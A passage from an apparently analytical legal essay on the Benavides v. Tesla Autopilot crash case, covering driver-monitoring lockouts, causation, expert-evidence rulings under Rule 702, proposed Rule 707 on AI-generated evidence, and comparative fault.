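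Comparing McGee's driving with and without the system would better distinguish between these explanations. At most 16% of the driving in the log is manual, and that may come mostly from car parks and short local trips. Phone records might give a better comparison. If he had driven the same commute in an earlier car, his calls, messages and app use on those trips would show whether he used his phone less when he had to steer. A lawyer preparing a similar case should request phone records as early as the car's records.

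A strikeout also does not show where McGee was looking, which is what the case was about. Autopilot monitored attention by measuring the turning force of the driver's hands on the wheel, so a strikeout shows only that he had his hands off the wheel and had ignored warnings to put them back.

### Whether a longer lockout would have helped

Because McGee could clear a strikeout by shifting into Park and back, Moore proposed a one-week suspension instead. Tesla replied that a week's suspension would have changed the timing of all later strikeouts, so nobody could say whether Autopilot would have been available on the night of the crash. Judge Bloom called this argument persuasive but did not consider it a reason to keep Moore's opinion from the jury.

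How much Tesla's objection matters depends on which rule Moore had in mind, and the order records two. Under one, every strikeout brings a week's suspension, and the objection hardly matters. McGee had a strikeout earlier on the final drive, so Autopilot would have been off by the time he reached the intersection, either because of that strikeout or because an earlier suspension was still running. The only exception is if an earlier suspension expired in the short time between that strikeout and the crash.

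Under the other rule, which suspends Autopilot only after three strikeouts, the result is much closer to one half. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, or about 1.8 a week. If he had one per trip and never changed his habits, he would have lost Autopilot partway through the third trip, and the suspension would then have covered about the next 1.8 trips. Out of every 4.8 trips, Autopilot would have been off late in the journey on about 2.8, or 58%. That is only just above one half, before accounting for the chance that he would have crashed while driving by hand.

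Moore also argued that McGee, who had restarted Autopilot within minutes, would have behaved better to avoid losing it for a week. Bloom saw no contradiction between this and the first argument, since McGee would either have been more careful or have been suspended. Moore relied on conversations with owners of cars that had a similar lockout for Full Self-Driving, who told him they stayed more alert to avoid it. He kept no names, dates or numbers. Bloom agreed with Tesla that this was not an empirical study, but accepted it as part of Moore's professional experience. She added that Tesla had since adopted a seven-day suspension itself and could hardly claim to have done so without considering the safety benefit.

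Tesla's change of policy is some evidence that the company expected longer lockouts to work, but it doesn't show how well they would. The threat of a longer lockout may not have been enough on its own, because a driver can avoid a lockout triggered by missing hands by keeping a hand on the wheel. According to Tesla, McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds before the crash, while he was feeling for his phone. A driver who feared a week without Autopilot could have done the same.

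### Whether a camera would have helped

Cummings answered that the car should have monitored McGee's face. She pointed out that the NTSB had called steering force a poor substitute for measuring engagement, and that other manufacturers used facial recognition. Tesla says that only four cars had driver-facing cameras at the time, and that holding the wheel was the usual test for a system that required hands on it. It also argues that a flaw in detecting when hands were off the wheel could not have mattered, because McGee's hands were on it. Bloom thought this proved the plaintiffs' point, because the system could not detect a driver who held the wheel without paying attention.

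Whether a camera would have prevented this crash depends on timing. On the braking figures used earlier, the car had to start braking about two seconds before the impact to stop short of the Tahoe. If McGee took two seconds to react to an alarm, it had to sound about four seconds before the impact. If the camera triggered the alarm only after he had looked away for three seconds, it would have prevented the crash only if he looked down at least seven seconds before the impact, when the car was some 640 feet away.

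Nobody can check where McGee was looking, because his car measured only the force on the steering wheel. In the Tempe crash, investigators used camera footage to time the operator's glances to within a second. The lack of a camera in McGee's car was an alleged defect, and it also left less evidence about that defect. A plaintiff could still argue that a camera would have caught many earlier glances on the same drive and shut Autopilot off well before the intersection. That argument doesn't depend on what happened in the last seven seconds.

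### What the driver expected

Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, as Marquette Law School notes. In those cases nobody can ask the driver what they were thinking. McGee survived, and his testimony was central to the plaintiffs' account.

McGee expected his "copilot" to help him stop, and believed that if there was a parked car, "it would stop and not hit it". By this account, he reached for the phone because he thought the car would stop if it needed to. Cummings summed up his attitude as "My car's got it", though McGee never used those words.

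McGee's other answers fit the plaintiffs' account less well. He knew that the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop at signs or traffic lights, and that stopping was his job. Tesla says he had stopped at that sign dozens of times and agreed that the car stopped there only because he pressed the brake. Knowing all this, he had no reason to think it safe to look at the floor as he approached the intersection. The plaintiffs' account is more plausible if he had lost track of where he was. His statement to the emergency operator that he "ended up missing the turn" supports that reading.

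The timing of an account can matter as much as its content. By the time McGee testified, the plaintiffs had sued him too, so he had reason to shift some of the blame to the car. But he had already told police at the scene that he had "been using cruise control" and looked down. That statement links his use of the system to his lapse, though only weakly, since he might have mentioned cruise control just to describe how he was driving.

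The plaintiffs also relied on what other people believed about Autopilot. Tesla had commissioned a survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself. NHTSA concluded that the name suggested drivers were not in control. Tesla later agreed to drop the name to avoid a suspension of its sales in California, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). None of this shows that the name misled McGee. Cummings had no study showing that the name confused users, and McGee said that Elon Musk's claims had not affected his decision to buy the car. The survey also measured a cruder mistake than McGee's. He thought only that the car would step in before a collision, not that it could drive itself.

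### NHTSA's investigation and the recall

The government's evidence covered far more drivers. NHTSA had investigated whether Autopilot made it harder for drivers to supervise the car, and found the system's controls too weak. In the crashes it examined, drivers often braked or steered late or not at all. This pattern appeared across every version of Tesla's hardware and in a wide range of circumstances.

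Tesla objects that the agency reached its conclusions five years after McGee's crash and was not investigating that crash. Tesla could not have foreseen McGee's behaviour in April 2019 from findings that did not yet exist, so the plaintiffs needed the NTSB's 2017 recommendations to show foreseeability. But the date of the agency's findings does not affect whether Autopilot makes drivers less attentive.

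A more serious limit is that NHTSA studied only crashes. Attentive drivers usually avoid a collision, so a collection of crashes will contain many inattentive drivers whatever system the cars have. Showing that Autopilot raised that number would require a comparison with similar driving without it. Still, the consistent pattern across hardware versions suggests that better sensors did not solve the problem, which points towards the driver's role.

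After Tesla's 2023 recall, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. It told Tesla that there had been 20 crashes since, 14 of which involved front-end collisions or drivers accidentally switching the system off. These figures cannot show whether the remedy reduced crashes without the number of miles driven before and after it.

The review supports the plaintiffs' view that Tesla's controls on drivers were too weak, even after Tesla had tried to improve them. But every crash of this kind in a car with the remedy makes it harder to accept Cummings's opinion that the remedy would probably have prevented McGee's crash.

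### From many drivers to one

Suppose researchers could measure *R*, the risk that a driver makes a particular fatal mistake with a system, divided by the risk without it. If the system only adds crashes and never prevents any, the probability that one such crash with the system would not have happened without it is 1 − 1/*R*.

| Risk with the system, relative to without | Share of crashes due to the system |
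|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 20% |
| 1.5 times | 33% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 3 times | 67% |
| 5 times | 80% |

A plaintiff with no other evidence would therefore need the system to more than double the risk.

The formula gives a minimum, because a system can prevent some crashes while causing others. For example, if drivers without the system have ten crashes per million trips, and the system prevents seven and causes five new ones, eight crashes remain. Crashes have fallen by a fifth, but five of the remaining eight, or 63%, would not have happened without the system. Before the crash, Tesla claimed in a published safety report that its cars were far safer with Autopilot on than without it. Even if that was correct, it would not refute the plaintiffs' claim. Drivers also tend to use such systems on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than roads with intersections, so crash rates need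 to be compared on similar roads.

A good study would have the same people drive the same roads with and without the system while cameras recorded their eyes and hands. It would need to last for weeks, because drivers may closely watch a system that is new to them and trust it only later. Researchers could also stage a hazard that the system does not handle and time how quickly the driver takes over. Such a study would still measure glances and reaction times, which are easier to observe than fatal crashes. Doubling the time people spend looking away may not double the number who drive through a stop sign. Volunteers who know they are being filmed may also behave better than usual.

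In Benavides, Cummings testified that recent data showed Tesla drivers became significantly less engaged after switching Autopilot on. That is relevant to how long McGee kept his eyes down. But without a study showing that Autopilot users looked away more often than other drivers, the jury had no value of *R* for the behaviour in dispute.

Even a precise figure would describe an average driver, and McGee was not average. His strikeouts suggest that Autopilot made him unusually complacent, which would raise the probability for him above the average. They may also show that he was careless in general, which would lower it, because a driver who takes such risks in any car is more likely to crash without Autopilot. A court therefore has to start with the group evidence and adjust it using what it knows about the individual.

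Judges have reasons to limit evidence about groups. WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defence side, reports that the court admitted only a narrow set of similar crashes from the plaintiffs' evidence of other Autopilot crashes. This keeps the jury from hearing a long list of accidents with little in common. It also removes much of the pattern that would show an effect on drivers, since a design that encourages inattention will produce many different kinds of crashes.

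### The argument that McGee was the sole cause

Tesla has used the driver's conduct as its main defence in other cases too. According to Fortune (2023), in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, its lawyers blamed "classic human error" and told jurors that the driver had been drinking, and the jury sided with Tesla. The plaintiffs argued that the software had turned the wheel too far, so their theory did not depend on how the system had affected the driver's attention. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that Benavides was the first of these trials in which the victim was outside the car.

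In its motion challenging the verdict, Tesla distinguishes complacent drivers, who let the car drive and stop watching, from reckless ones. Tesla says McGee was driving the car himself, because he was holding the wheel and pressing the accelerator, so features meant to keep complacent drivers alert would have had no effect on him. It adds that the car gave him one audible and four visual alerts to put his hands on the wheel in the 75 seconds before the crash. It also cites a Florida decision that a jury may not consider a manufacturer's liability where the person responsible for the injury intentionally misused the product.

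The strongest evidence that Autopilot's design did not change McGee's behavior is that he was pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs' experts agreed that limiting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have kept him from speeding. But he pressed the pedal no more than 20% of the way, and the parties agreed that Autopilot stays on at that level, so the car kept steering. A driver can be impatient about his speed and still be complacent about steering, so McGee's use of the accelerator does not rule out complacency.

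The warnings help Tesla less than one would expect from their number. According to Judge Bloom's order, McGee received no alert in the last 66 seconds before impact except a visual one 1.65 seconds before it. The other warnings had therefore come more than a mile earlier, and McGee was unlikely to notice the visual alert because he was looking at the floor.

As for intentional misuse, McGee chose to use Autopilot on that road and to reach for his phone, but he did not choose to run the stop sign. He was also using Autopilot to steer, on a road where the software allowed it, which is different from using a product for something it was never meant to do. The plaintiffs could add that Tesla's own records showed 23 instances of his inattention over three months, which makes his carelessness hard to call unforeseeable.

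Bloom rejected the sole-cause argument before trial, partly because McGee had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The plaintiffs had offered evidence that Autopilot's design led drivers, and McGee in particular, to rely on it too much. If Tesla had removed or reduced that danger, he would probably have paid more attention. Under the substantial-factor test, that was enough to send the question of causation to a jury.

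At that stage a judge has to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so the ruling meant only that a reasonable jury could agree with them. The jury did agree, finding that both the defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". She refused in February 2026.

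The first link in the plaintiffs' argument is stronger than the second. Based on the log, a stricter lockout would probably have left McGee without Autopilot at the intersection. The claim that he would then have looked up in time rests on experts' judgment and a sensible account of how people drive, without any measurements to support it. Another jury could reasonably have found for Tesla on the same evidence.

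### Deaths after chatbot use

Courts face a related question when families sue chatbot makers over a death. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go forward. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, unless the defendant had a duty to prevent it or brought about the state of mind that led to it. Families therefore argue, as the Benavides plaintiffs did, that the design helped produce the act the company blames. Bloom's order cites the Garcia ruling for the principle that a person's knowledge of a product's risks can defeat proximate cause, but a court may hesitate to assume that a child had such knowledge. The evidence is better in one respect than in a car crash,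 because a saved conversation contains both what the user wrote and how the system replied. It still doesn't show what the user would have done without the chatbot, and the user may already have been at risk of suicide before the first message.

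## Getting the expert evidence before a jury

Two expert witnesses, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, supplied most of the reasoning that connected Autopilot's design to McGee's driving. Florida law requires expert testimony to prove a design defect, and the judge decides before trial whether the jury may hear it, which American lawyers call gatekeeping. Tesla asked Judge Bloom to exclude both experts, arguing that the plaintiffs could not prove their case without them, whatever the car's log showed.

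### The test for expert testimony

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs experts in federal courts. Since an amendment in December 2023, the side that calls an expert must show that four things are more likely than not true:

- The expert's knowledge will help the jury.
- The expert has relied on enough facts or data.
- The expert has used reliable principles and methods.
- The expert has applied them reliably to the facts of the case.

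The Supreme Court had already applied this standard of proof to questions of admissibility in 1987. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), many courts had still been leaving the rule's requirements for juries to weigh, so the drafters wrote the standard into its text. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee.

In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court made judges responsible for checking an expert's method. A judge usually asks whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often the technique gives wrong answers, and whether other specialists accept it. These factors suit a laboratory better than a crash investigation, and a judge may use others. An engineer may rely mainly on experience, but must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion.

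If the judge excludes an expert's opinion, the jury never hears it, and a plaintiff with no other expert may lose before trial. The other side can still challenge an opinion that the judge admits, through cross-examination and its own experts. For example, if an expert calculates McGee's impact speed by assuming that the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the other side can ask the expert in front of the jury whether the figure should be 6. If an expert gives an impact speed without any calculation, the other side has nothing to cross-examine, and the judge should exclude the opinion.

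### The plaintiffs' experts

Moore reconstructs accidents, and Cummings specialises in the safety of autonomous systems. Tesla accepted that both were qualified but challenged their methods. In a June 2025 order, Judge Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled on each opinion separately.

| Subject | Moore | Cummings |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Admitted | Admitted |
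| Use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Admitted | Admitted |
| No warning or braking | Admitted | Admitted |
| Training of new owners | Excluded | Admitted |
| Beta (unfinished) software | Excluded | Not challenged by Tesla |

Moore's opinion on driver monitoring relied on McGee's lockout log and on his conversations with other owners. Bloom admitted the opinion even though nobody could be sure a one-week lockout would have been in effect that night, because the law requires expert testimony to be reliable, not certain. She also rejected the idea that an engineer must run tests before giving an opinion.

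Moore had documents to support his opinion on unsuitable roads. Tesla's own description of where Autopilot's steering worked did not fit Card Sound Road, which had cross traffic, cyclists, pedestrians, a toll booth and no central divider. The car's navigation system could identify the class of road, and the software already had an "Unavailable" state that could have kept the steering off. Tesla argued that a Level 2 system leaves the driver to decide where to use it. But its cars already did not let drivers engage Autopilot's functions with a seatbelt unfastened, a door open or the headlights off, which weakens the claim that the driver alone decides.

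That evidence supports a defect much better than it supports causation. Bloom accepted Moore's opinion on whether McGee would have avoided the crash if he had been steering, for the same reasons she had accepted his view of the lockout. Moore was an experienced engineer, and a driver who has to steer will probably pay more attention. She added that Moore did not have to rule out every other possibility. This was the least supported opinion she admitted from him, since he had said he would be guessing about what McGee would have done.

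To show that the car failed to warn or brake, Moore used the log and the augmented video, which recorded the obstacles the car detected but no response to them. Tesla said that its braking system was never meant to stop for the side of a parked vehicle. Bloom replied that Moore considered that very limitation defective. Moore did not have to name another car that would have stopped, because Florida's consumer-expectation test does not require an alternative design.

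The two excluded opinions lacked this link between evidence and conclusion. Moore said that Tesla had trained new owners too little and that this had raised the risk of the crash. He had spoken to more than 50 Tesla customers who had received no training, but those conversations showed only that training was missing. He did not explain what McGee should have learned, what standard Tesla should have met, or why training would have made the crash less likely. His conversations about lockouts were just as informal, but in those the owners described changing how they drove, which was what he needed to prove.

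Moore also said that Tesla had exposed McGee to serious risk by letting him use beta software. When Tesla's lawyers questioned him about this opinion, he answered that it "speaks for itself". The plaintiffs' lawyers tried to explain it, but they quoted their own complaint rather than their expert. Bloom excluded both opinions as *ipse dixit* (Latin for "he himself said it"), the courts' term for a conclusion supported only by the expert's word.

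Cummings had not done a study of her own and conceded that on several points nobody else had either. Bloom admitted her opinions because she drew on other records. For driver monitoring, Cummings used NTSB and NHTSA findings and other manufacturers' practices. For unsuitable roads, she cited the owner's manual, which indicated that Tesla had labelled barriers for its vision system only on or near freeways and highways. In her view, this left Autopilot effectively blind to obstacles on a road like Card Sound Road. Tesla answered that no standards body required it to restrict the system, but in Florida compliance with industry standards is only evidence that a product is safe and is not conclusive.

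Cummings's opinion on training succeeded where Moore's had failed. McGee had testified that he received no training and had not known he could open the manual on the touchscreen. Tesla's own experts confirmed that the company gave drivers no formal instruction and that they learned mostly by trial and error. Cummings connected this to the crash by reasoning that, because nobody had taught McGee the system's limits, he believed it would stop for a parked car and so took less care. Tesla could challenge that reasoning, because McGee also said he knew the car would not stop at signs, whereas it could not challenge an opinion that "speaks for itself".

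Tesla also complained that if two experts gave the same opinions, jurors would be led to decide by counting experts. Bloom answered that a quarterback and a physicist might both explain how best to throw a football, and a jury could learn from each. She left any real repetition to be dealt with at trial.

### Tesla's track tests

The plaintiffs tried to exclude evidence too. Tesla's expert Ryan Harrington had tested a Mercedes-Benz S560, a Subaru Legacy and a Volvo S60, all from 2019, to find out whether their collision warnings and automatic brakes would have prevented the crash. Tesla wanted the jury to conclude that no car on sale that year could have prevented it.

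When a test recreates an accident, courts require its conditions to be "substantially similar" to the real ones, meaning close enough in the respects that matter for a fair comparison. Jurors may treat a filmed re-enactment as if it were the event, so a misleading one can seriously distort their judgment. The rule does not cover demonstrations of a general principle. In Heath v. Suzuki, the Eleventh Circuit did not apply it to footage of test vehicles rolling over, which the manufacturer had offered only to explain the physics.

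Tesla argued that only Harrington's last set of tests recreated the crash, and that the others illustrated the technology of the time. Bloom applied the rule to all three sets, because Tesla wanted the jury to draw the same inference from each.

| Tests | Conditions | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 25 mph, approaching the back of a dummy car in the same lane | Excluded |
| Night, warnings only | About 60 mph, approaching the side of a dummy car or a real Tahoe, with the driver swerving away at the end | Admitted |
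| Night, full scene | McGee's speed, a robot driver, a black 2010 Tahoe, a stop sign and a flashing red light | Admitted |

The daylight tests differed from the crash in lighting, speed, and the position and angle of the other vehicle. The parties were arguing about whether a car should detect the side of a vehicle outside its lane at night, so Bloom found that the tests offered no insight into the dispute. That may undervalue them, because they could have served to check that the car's equipment worked in an easy test, which is useful to know if the car fails a hard one.

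In the night tests of warnings, the driver steered away when the car was about 141 feet from the target, 1.6 seconds before it would have hit, and there was no stop sign or flashing light. Bloom did not think these differences mattered, because the test matched the crash up to the point when a warning should have sounded. The braking figures used earlier support her. A car at that speed needs about 180 feet to stop, so a warning after the point where the test driver swerved would have come too late to prevent the collision.

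The plaintiffs' strongest objection was that Harrington had switched off the driver assistance in every car. Tesla said this matched the crash because McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator, but the plaintiffs said Autopilot was still on. That dispute was for the jury to decide, so Bloom admitted both sets of night tests. She said she would probably tell the jurors that the assistance had been off in Harrington's tests.

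In its post-verdict motion, Tesla said tests of the most advanced 2019 vehicles had shown that none could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. Tests of three models are reasonable evidence of what the industry could do, but they do not establish Tesla's further claim that no vehicle "anywhere in the world" would have stopped. The tests also concern only one of the plaintiffs' three theories. Whether a Volvo would have braked for the Tahoe has no bearing on whether McGee would have looked up if Autopilot had refused to engage.

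### Other crashes

The similarity rule also applies to a plaintiff's evidence of other crashes, and how strict it is depends on what the evidence is meant to prove. A plaintiff who offers an earlier crash as evidence that the product is defective, or that the defect caused this injury, has to show a close match. The standard is looser when the plaintiff offers the crash to prove notice, meaning that the manufacturer knew of a danger, because a company may learn of a problem from crashes that differ in many details.

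Bloom's rulings followed this distinction, according to *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), a summary on the legal research site Midpage. Tesla had acknowledged 18 other accidents in its written answers to the plaintiffs. The jury could hear those answers but no further details, because the plaintiffs had not shown how similar the accidents were. Bloom admitted 211 NHTSA crash reports under the looser standard, but only as evidence of notice.

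Jurors may use 211 crashes to decide what Tesla knew, but not to decide whether Autopilot was dangerous. Keeping the two questions separate is difficult, because the number could influence their answers to both. Tesla argues in its motion that admitting evidence of other accidents was one of the errors that entitle it to a new trial. The plaintiffs still had a reason to want the reports, because whether Tesla could foresee McGee's carelessness depended on what it knew before April 2019.

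### The NTSB's reports

The most thorough public reconstructions of these crashes come from the NTSB, but a federal statute bars its reports from lawsuits for damages. The plaintiffs wanted to use reports on earlier Autopilot crashes, so they argued that the ban covered only a report on the accident in dispute. They also argued that it covered the agency's conclusions but not its factual findings. According to Midpage's summary, Bloom rejected both arguments in July 2025 and held that no part of an NTSB report is admissible in any civil suit for damages.

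The ban protects the agency's work, because companies would have more reason to treat investigators as opponents if the agency's conclusions could decide lawsuits. But it also makes the findings harder to prove in court. The family of the woman who died in Tempe, for example, could not have used the NTSB's report to prove to a jury that the software kept discarding her previous positions. They would have needed an expert to work that out again from Uber's data. The agency's regulations ease this problem a little by letting parties use its investigators' separate factual reports, which contain no finding of probable cause.

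The ban is also in tension with the rulings on experts. In June, Bloom found Cummings's opinion on driver monitoring reliable partly because it drew on NTSB investigations, but by the time Cummings testified, the jury could not read the reports behind it. Experts may often rely on inadmissible material, though jurors then have to judge the opinion without seeing some of its best support.

### Whether an untested opinion is enough

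After the verdict, Tesla asked Bloom to reconsider her rulings on the experts. Weisgram v. Marley, a Supreme Court decision from 2000, allows a court to exclude expert testimony that should not have been admitted and then decide whether the remaining evidence supports the verdict. Tesla cited a 2024 case over the price of televised American football, in which a court in California did this and threw out a $4.7 billion verdict.

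The first of Tesla's two main complaints was that Moore and Cummings had never identified a 2019 car with all the features they recommended. Tesla added that Moore had volunteered on the stand that he drives a Model S and considers it the best car he has had. This complaint matters under the risk-utility test, but much less under the consumer-expectation test, because a whole industry can fall short of what buyers reasonably expect.

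Tesla's complaint about causation is stronger. It said that the experts had only their own belief that a different design would have changed McGee's behaviour, and cited Hughes v. Kia Motors (2014), in which the Eleventh Circuit rejected a causation expert who had not explained how he tested his hypothesis. Moore had not tested his either. He had a log, an account of McGee's habits and an explanation that the jury could follow. Bloom relied on decisions that allow an engineer to give an opinion on that basis, but those decisions mostly concern how products work. An engineer's experience is a weaker substitute for data when the question is what a particular driver would have done.

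Tesla also relied on the 2023 amendment, whose official note warns judges not to excuse a flawed method by calling its flaws a question of weight. Bloom's order is vulnerable on this point. Her summary of the law correctly puts the burden on the side calling the expert, but it cites only decisions from before the amendment. In admitting two of Moore's opinions, she wrote that his methods were not "so unreliable" that she should exclude them. That wording implies that the opponent must show a serious flaw, but under the rule the proponent must show reliability. But she also expressly found the opinions reliable and gave her reasons, so the wording may not have affected the result.

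Bloom let the verdict stand in February 2026, and Tesla can now make the argument on appeal. Appeals courts give trial judges wide discretion over experts, but much less over which legal standard to apply. Tesla's best chance of overturning these rulings is therefore to persuade the Eleventh Circuit that Bloom used the wrong standard.

Few driver-assistance lawsuits have reached a ruling on causation experts. The closest comparison from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida is *Riley v. Tesla, Inc.*, the battery case whose fire-retardant claim later failed on appeal. The 18-year-old driver lost control at about 116 mph on a curve with a 25 mph limit, and his car hit five objects. His family's biomechanical engineer concluded that none of the impacts was likely to have killed someone in the driver's seat, which would leave the fire as the cause of death. Tesla objected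 that the engineer had relied on crash tests with a single impact.

The family's three experts then filed affidavits explaining their methods more fully, but the deadline for expert evidence had passed. The family argued that an expert did not have to show reliability until someone challenged it. The court disagreed, because the side calling an expert must show reliability from the start. It also noted that a court normally excludes late expert evidence unless the delay was justified or harmless.

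That rule is harsh on plaintiffs in cases about driving software because the most useful data may arrive late. The Benavides plaintiffs found the snapshot more than three years after the estate sued. If they had found it after the deadline for expert reports, their experts would have needed the court's permission to use it and would have had to show that the delay was not their fault.

### Experts who cannot see inside the system

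Cummings could describe what McGee's car did but could not explain why. The car had detected obstacles, but neither its automatic brakes nor its collision warning responded, although both could operate at up to 90 mph. Autopilot also shut itself off just before the impact, and the car did not indicate why.

Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the automatic brakes or the brakes had failed independently. The plaintiffs explained that the functions depend heavily on one another and that complex algorithms make their relationship "opaque". Tesla argued that an expert who did not understand how the functions interacted could not say that the system was defective. Judge Bloom held that Cummings did not need to understand the interaction, because under the consumer-expectation test it was enough that the car failed to do what an ordinary buyer would expect after hearing Tesla's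 public statements about it.

It also helped that Tesla had made all the functions, so it was responsible whether Autopilot or the brakes were at fault, and the jury did not have to decide which had failed. If one company had supplied the brakes and another the driving software, the same uncertainty could have defeated the claim against both. And where a state requires the plaintiff to prove a safer alternative design, an expert who cannot say which function failed will struggle to say what the manufacturer should have changed.

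Learned systems make this harder. Investigators could explain the Tempe crash because Uber's software worked in separate stages that left records. Some newer systems use a single trained network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. The network's behaviour comes from millions of numerical settings adjusted during training, and no line of code sets when the car should stop for a parked vehicle, so an expert could read the entire program without learning why the car failed to stop.

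An expert can still learn about the cause of a failure by testing how the system behaves. With the original software and recorded sensor data, Moore could have changed one suspected cause at a time, such as the lighting or the Tahoe's sideways position, and observed when the car began to brake. If it braked for the same Tahoe in daylight, darkness was one of the causes. Identifying the conditions that produced the failure is often enough to prove causation, even if nobody can explain how the network represents them.

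The manufacturer usually holds everything needed for that test. Courts can order it to let the other side's experts examine confidential code, normally on condition that they tell nobody else. That condition makes it hard to satisfy two of the Daubert factors, because the experts cannot submit their work for peer review and other specialists cannot repeat it to measure how often the method is wrong. The manufacturer's own engineers face the same questions about a private simulator, but they know how it performs.

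The quality of expert evidence also depends on each side's budget. For the full-scene tests, Harrington's team bought a black 2010 Tahoe for each run and used a robot to drive into it, while Moore's evidence about lockouts came from talking to Tesla owners. That difference reflects money as well as how carefully each expert worked. It would be greater in a case with smaller injuries, where proper testing could cost more than the plaintiff hopes to win.

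### Simulations and proposed Rule 707

An expert who presents a simulation must satisfy Rule 702 by showing that the inputs are sound and the simulator gives reliable results. An unmodified replay that matches the real crash is good evidence of reliability. A judge may also treat the simulation as a recreation and ask whether it is substantially similar to the crash. The side offering the simulation must also show that it is what they say it is. Rule 901(b)(9) lets them do this with evidence that a process or system produces an accurate result. The Texas Law Review essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* considers what would happen if the rule-makers removed that rule, partly because critics think it confuses authenticity with reliability.

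The rules of evidence have a gap when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. A technician might press a button and print the answer without knowing how the program reached it. Furman points out that opposing lawyers cannot cross-examine a program, and that Rule 702, which requires reliable methods, does not clearly apply if no expert testifies. Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to the output itself.

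The proposal has not become law. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives its history. The committee that oversees all the federal court rules approved a draft for public comment in June 2025, and the comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The drafting committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). In June 2026 the overseeing committee took no action on the proposal and sent it back for further study.

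Some commenters thought it too early for a rule, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters considered the draft's term "machine-generated" too broad. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

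The committee's revised draft, which Furman's report prints in full, covers only artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as independent validation tests. The side offering the evidence would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice.

The committee planned a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs the rule, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* by LCJ, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the project. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that the existing rules already deal with experts who use AI, and that the gap concerns ordinary witnesses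 who repeat what a program told them, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

In most car cases both sides hire experts, so Rule 702 applies already. But the revised draft defines AI broadly enough to include driving software, so it could affect how lawyers use a car's own records, depending on what they want to prove. When the Benavides plaintiffs showed the jury that McGee's car had labelled a pedestrian, they were proving what the software had detected, and the label was evidence of that even if it was wrong. A manufacturer might instead offer a record that a driver-facing camera had classified the driver as distracted, to prove that the driver was distracted. The accuracy of the classification would matter a great deal, and under the draft the manufacturer would normally need an expert to defend it. In England, the presumption about computers would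 put that burden on the driver instead.

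## Dividing responsibility among the contributors

Once jurors accept that both a driver and a carmaker helped cause a crash, they assign each a percentage of the responsibility, which the court uses to work out who pays what. Expert evidence about braking distances or lockouts can show that something was a cause, but it does not produce a percentage. The Benavides jury assigned 67% to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and its verdict includes no explanation for that split.

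### Comparative fault and joint liability

The law must determine how the injured person's own fault affects the damages and how multiple wrongdoers share the rest. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the rules in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* with an injury valued at $100,000.

Under comparative fault, the court reduces the injured person's damages by their own percentage of fault, so someone 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss recovers $99,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, which a few American states keep, that person would recover nothing. Most states have compromised by reducing damages in proportion to the person's fault until it reaches a cut-off, usually 50% or 51%, at which they recover nothing. Where the cut-off is 50%, a person 49% at fault receives $51,000 and a person 50% at fault receives nothing.

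The simplest rule for dividing damages among wrongdoers is several liability, under which each pays only its own percentage. Under joint and several liability, the injured person may collect the whole amount owed from any one of them. Suppose a crash causes $100,000 in losses, and the victim is 1% at fault, a rich company 1% and a driver with no savings 98%. The company owes $1,000 under several liability, but the victim can demand $99,000 from it under joint and several liability. The company can usually then sue the driver for his share, but it may never see the money. The rules therefore differ mainly in who bears the loss when a wrongdoer cannot pay. Supporters of joint liability say an innocent victim should not bear it, and opponents say a defendant who was barely at fault should not bear it either.

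Some states apply joint liability only to a defendant whose share of the fault passes a threshold. Pennsylvania's threshold is 60%. In Spencer v. Johnson, a jury there assigned 45% of the fault to an employer and 19% to its employee. The court added the two shares because an employer answers for its employees' fault, and the 64% total made the employer jointly liable. Other states use several liability but divide an uncollectible share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. In Ambriz v. Kress, a California court split a bankrupt defendant's share two to one between an injured driver who was 20% at fault and a defendant who was 10% at fault.

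All these rules apply to harm that cannot be divided. If the evidence shows which injuries came from which causes, as it might for the dragging in the Cruise crash, the court can first match each injury to the parties who caused it, then divide responsibility by percentage only among the parties who caused the same injury.

### The Benavides award

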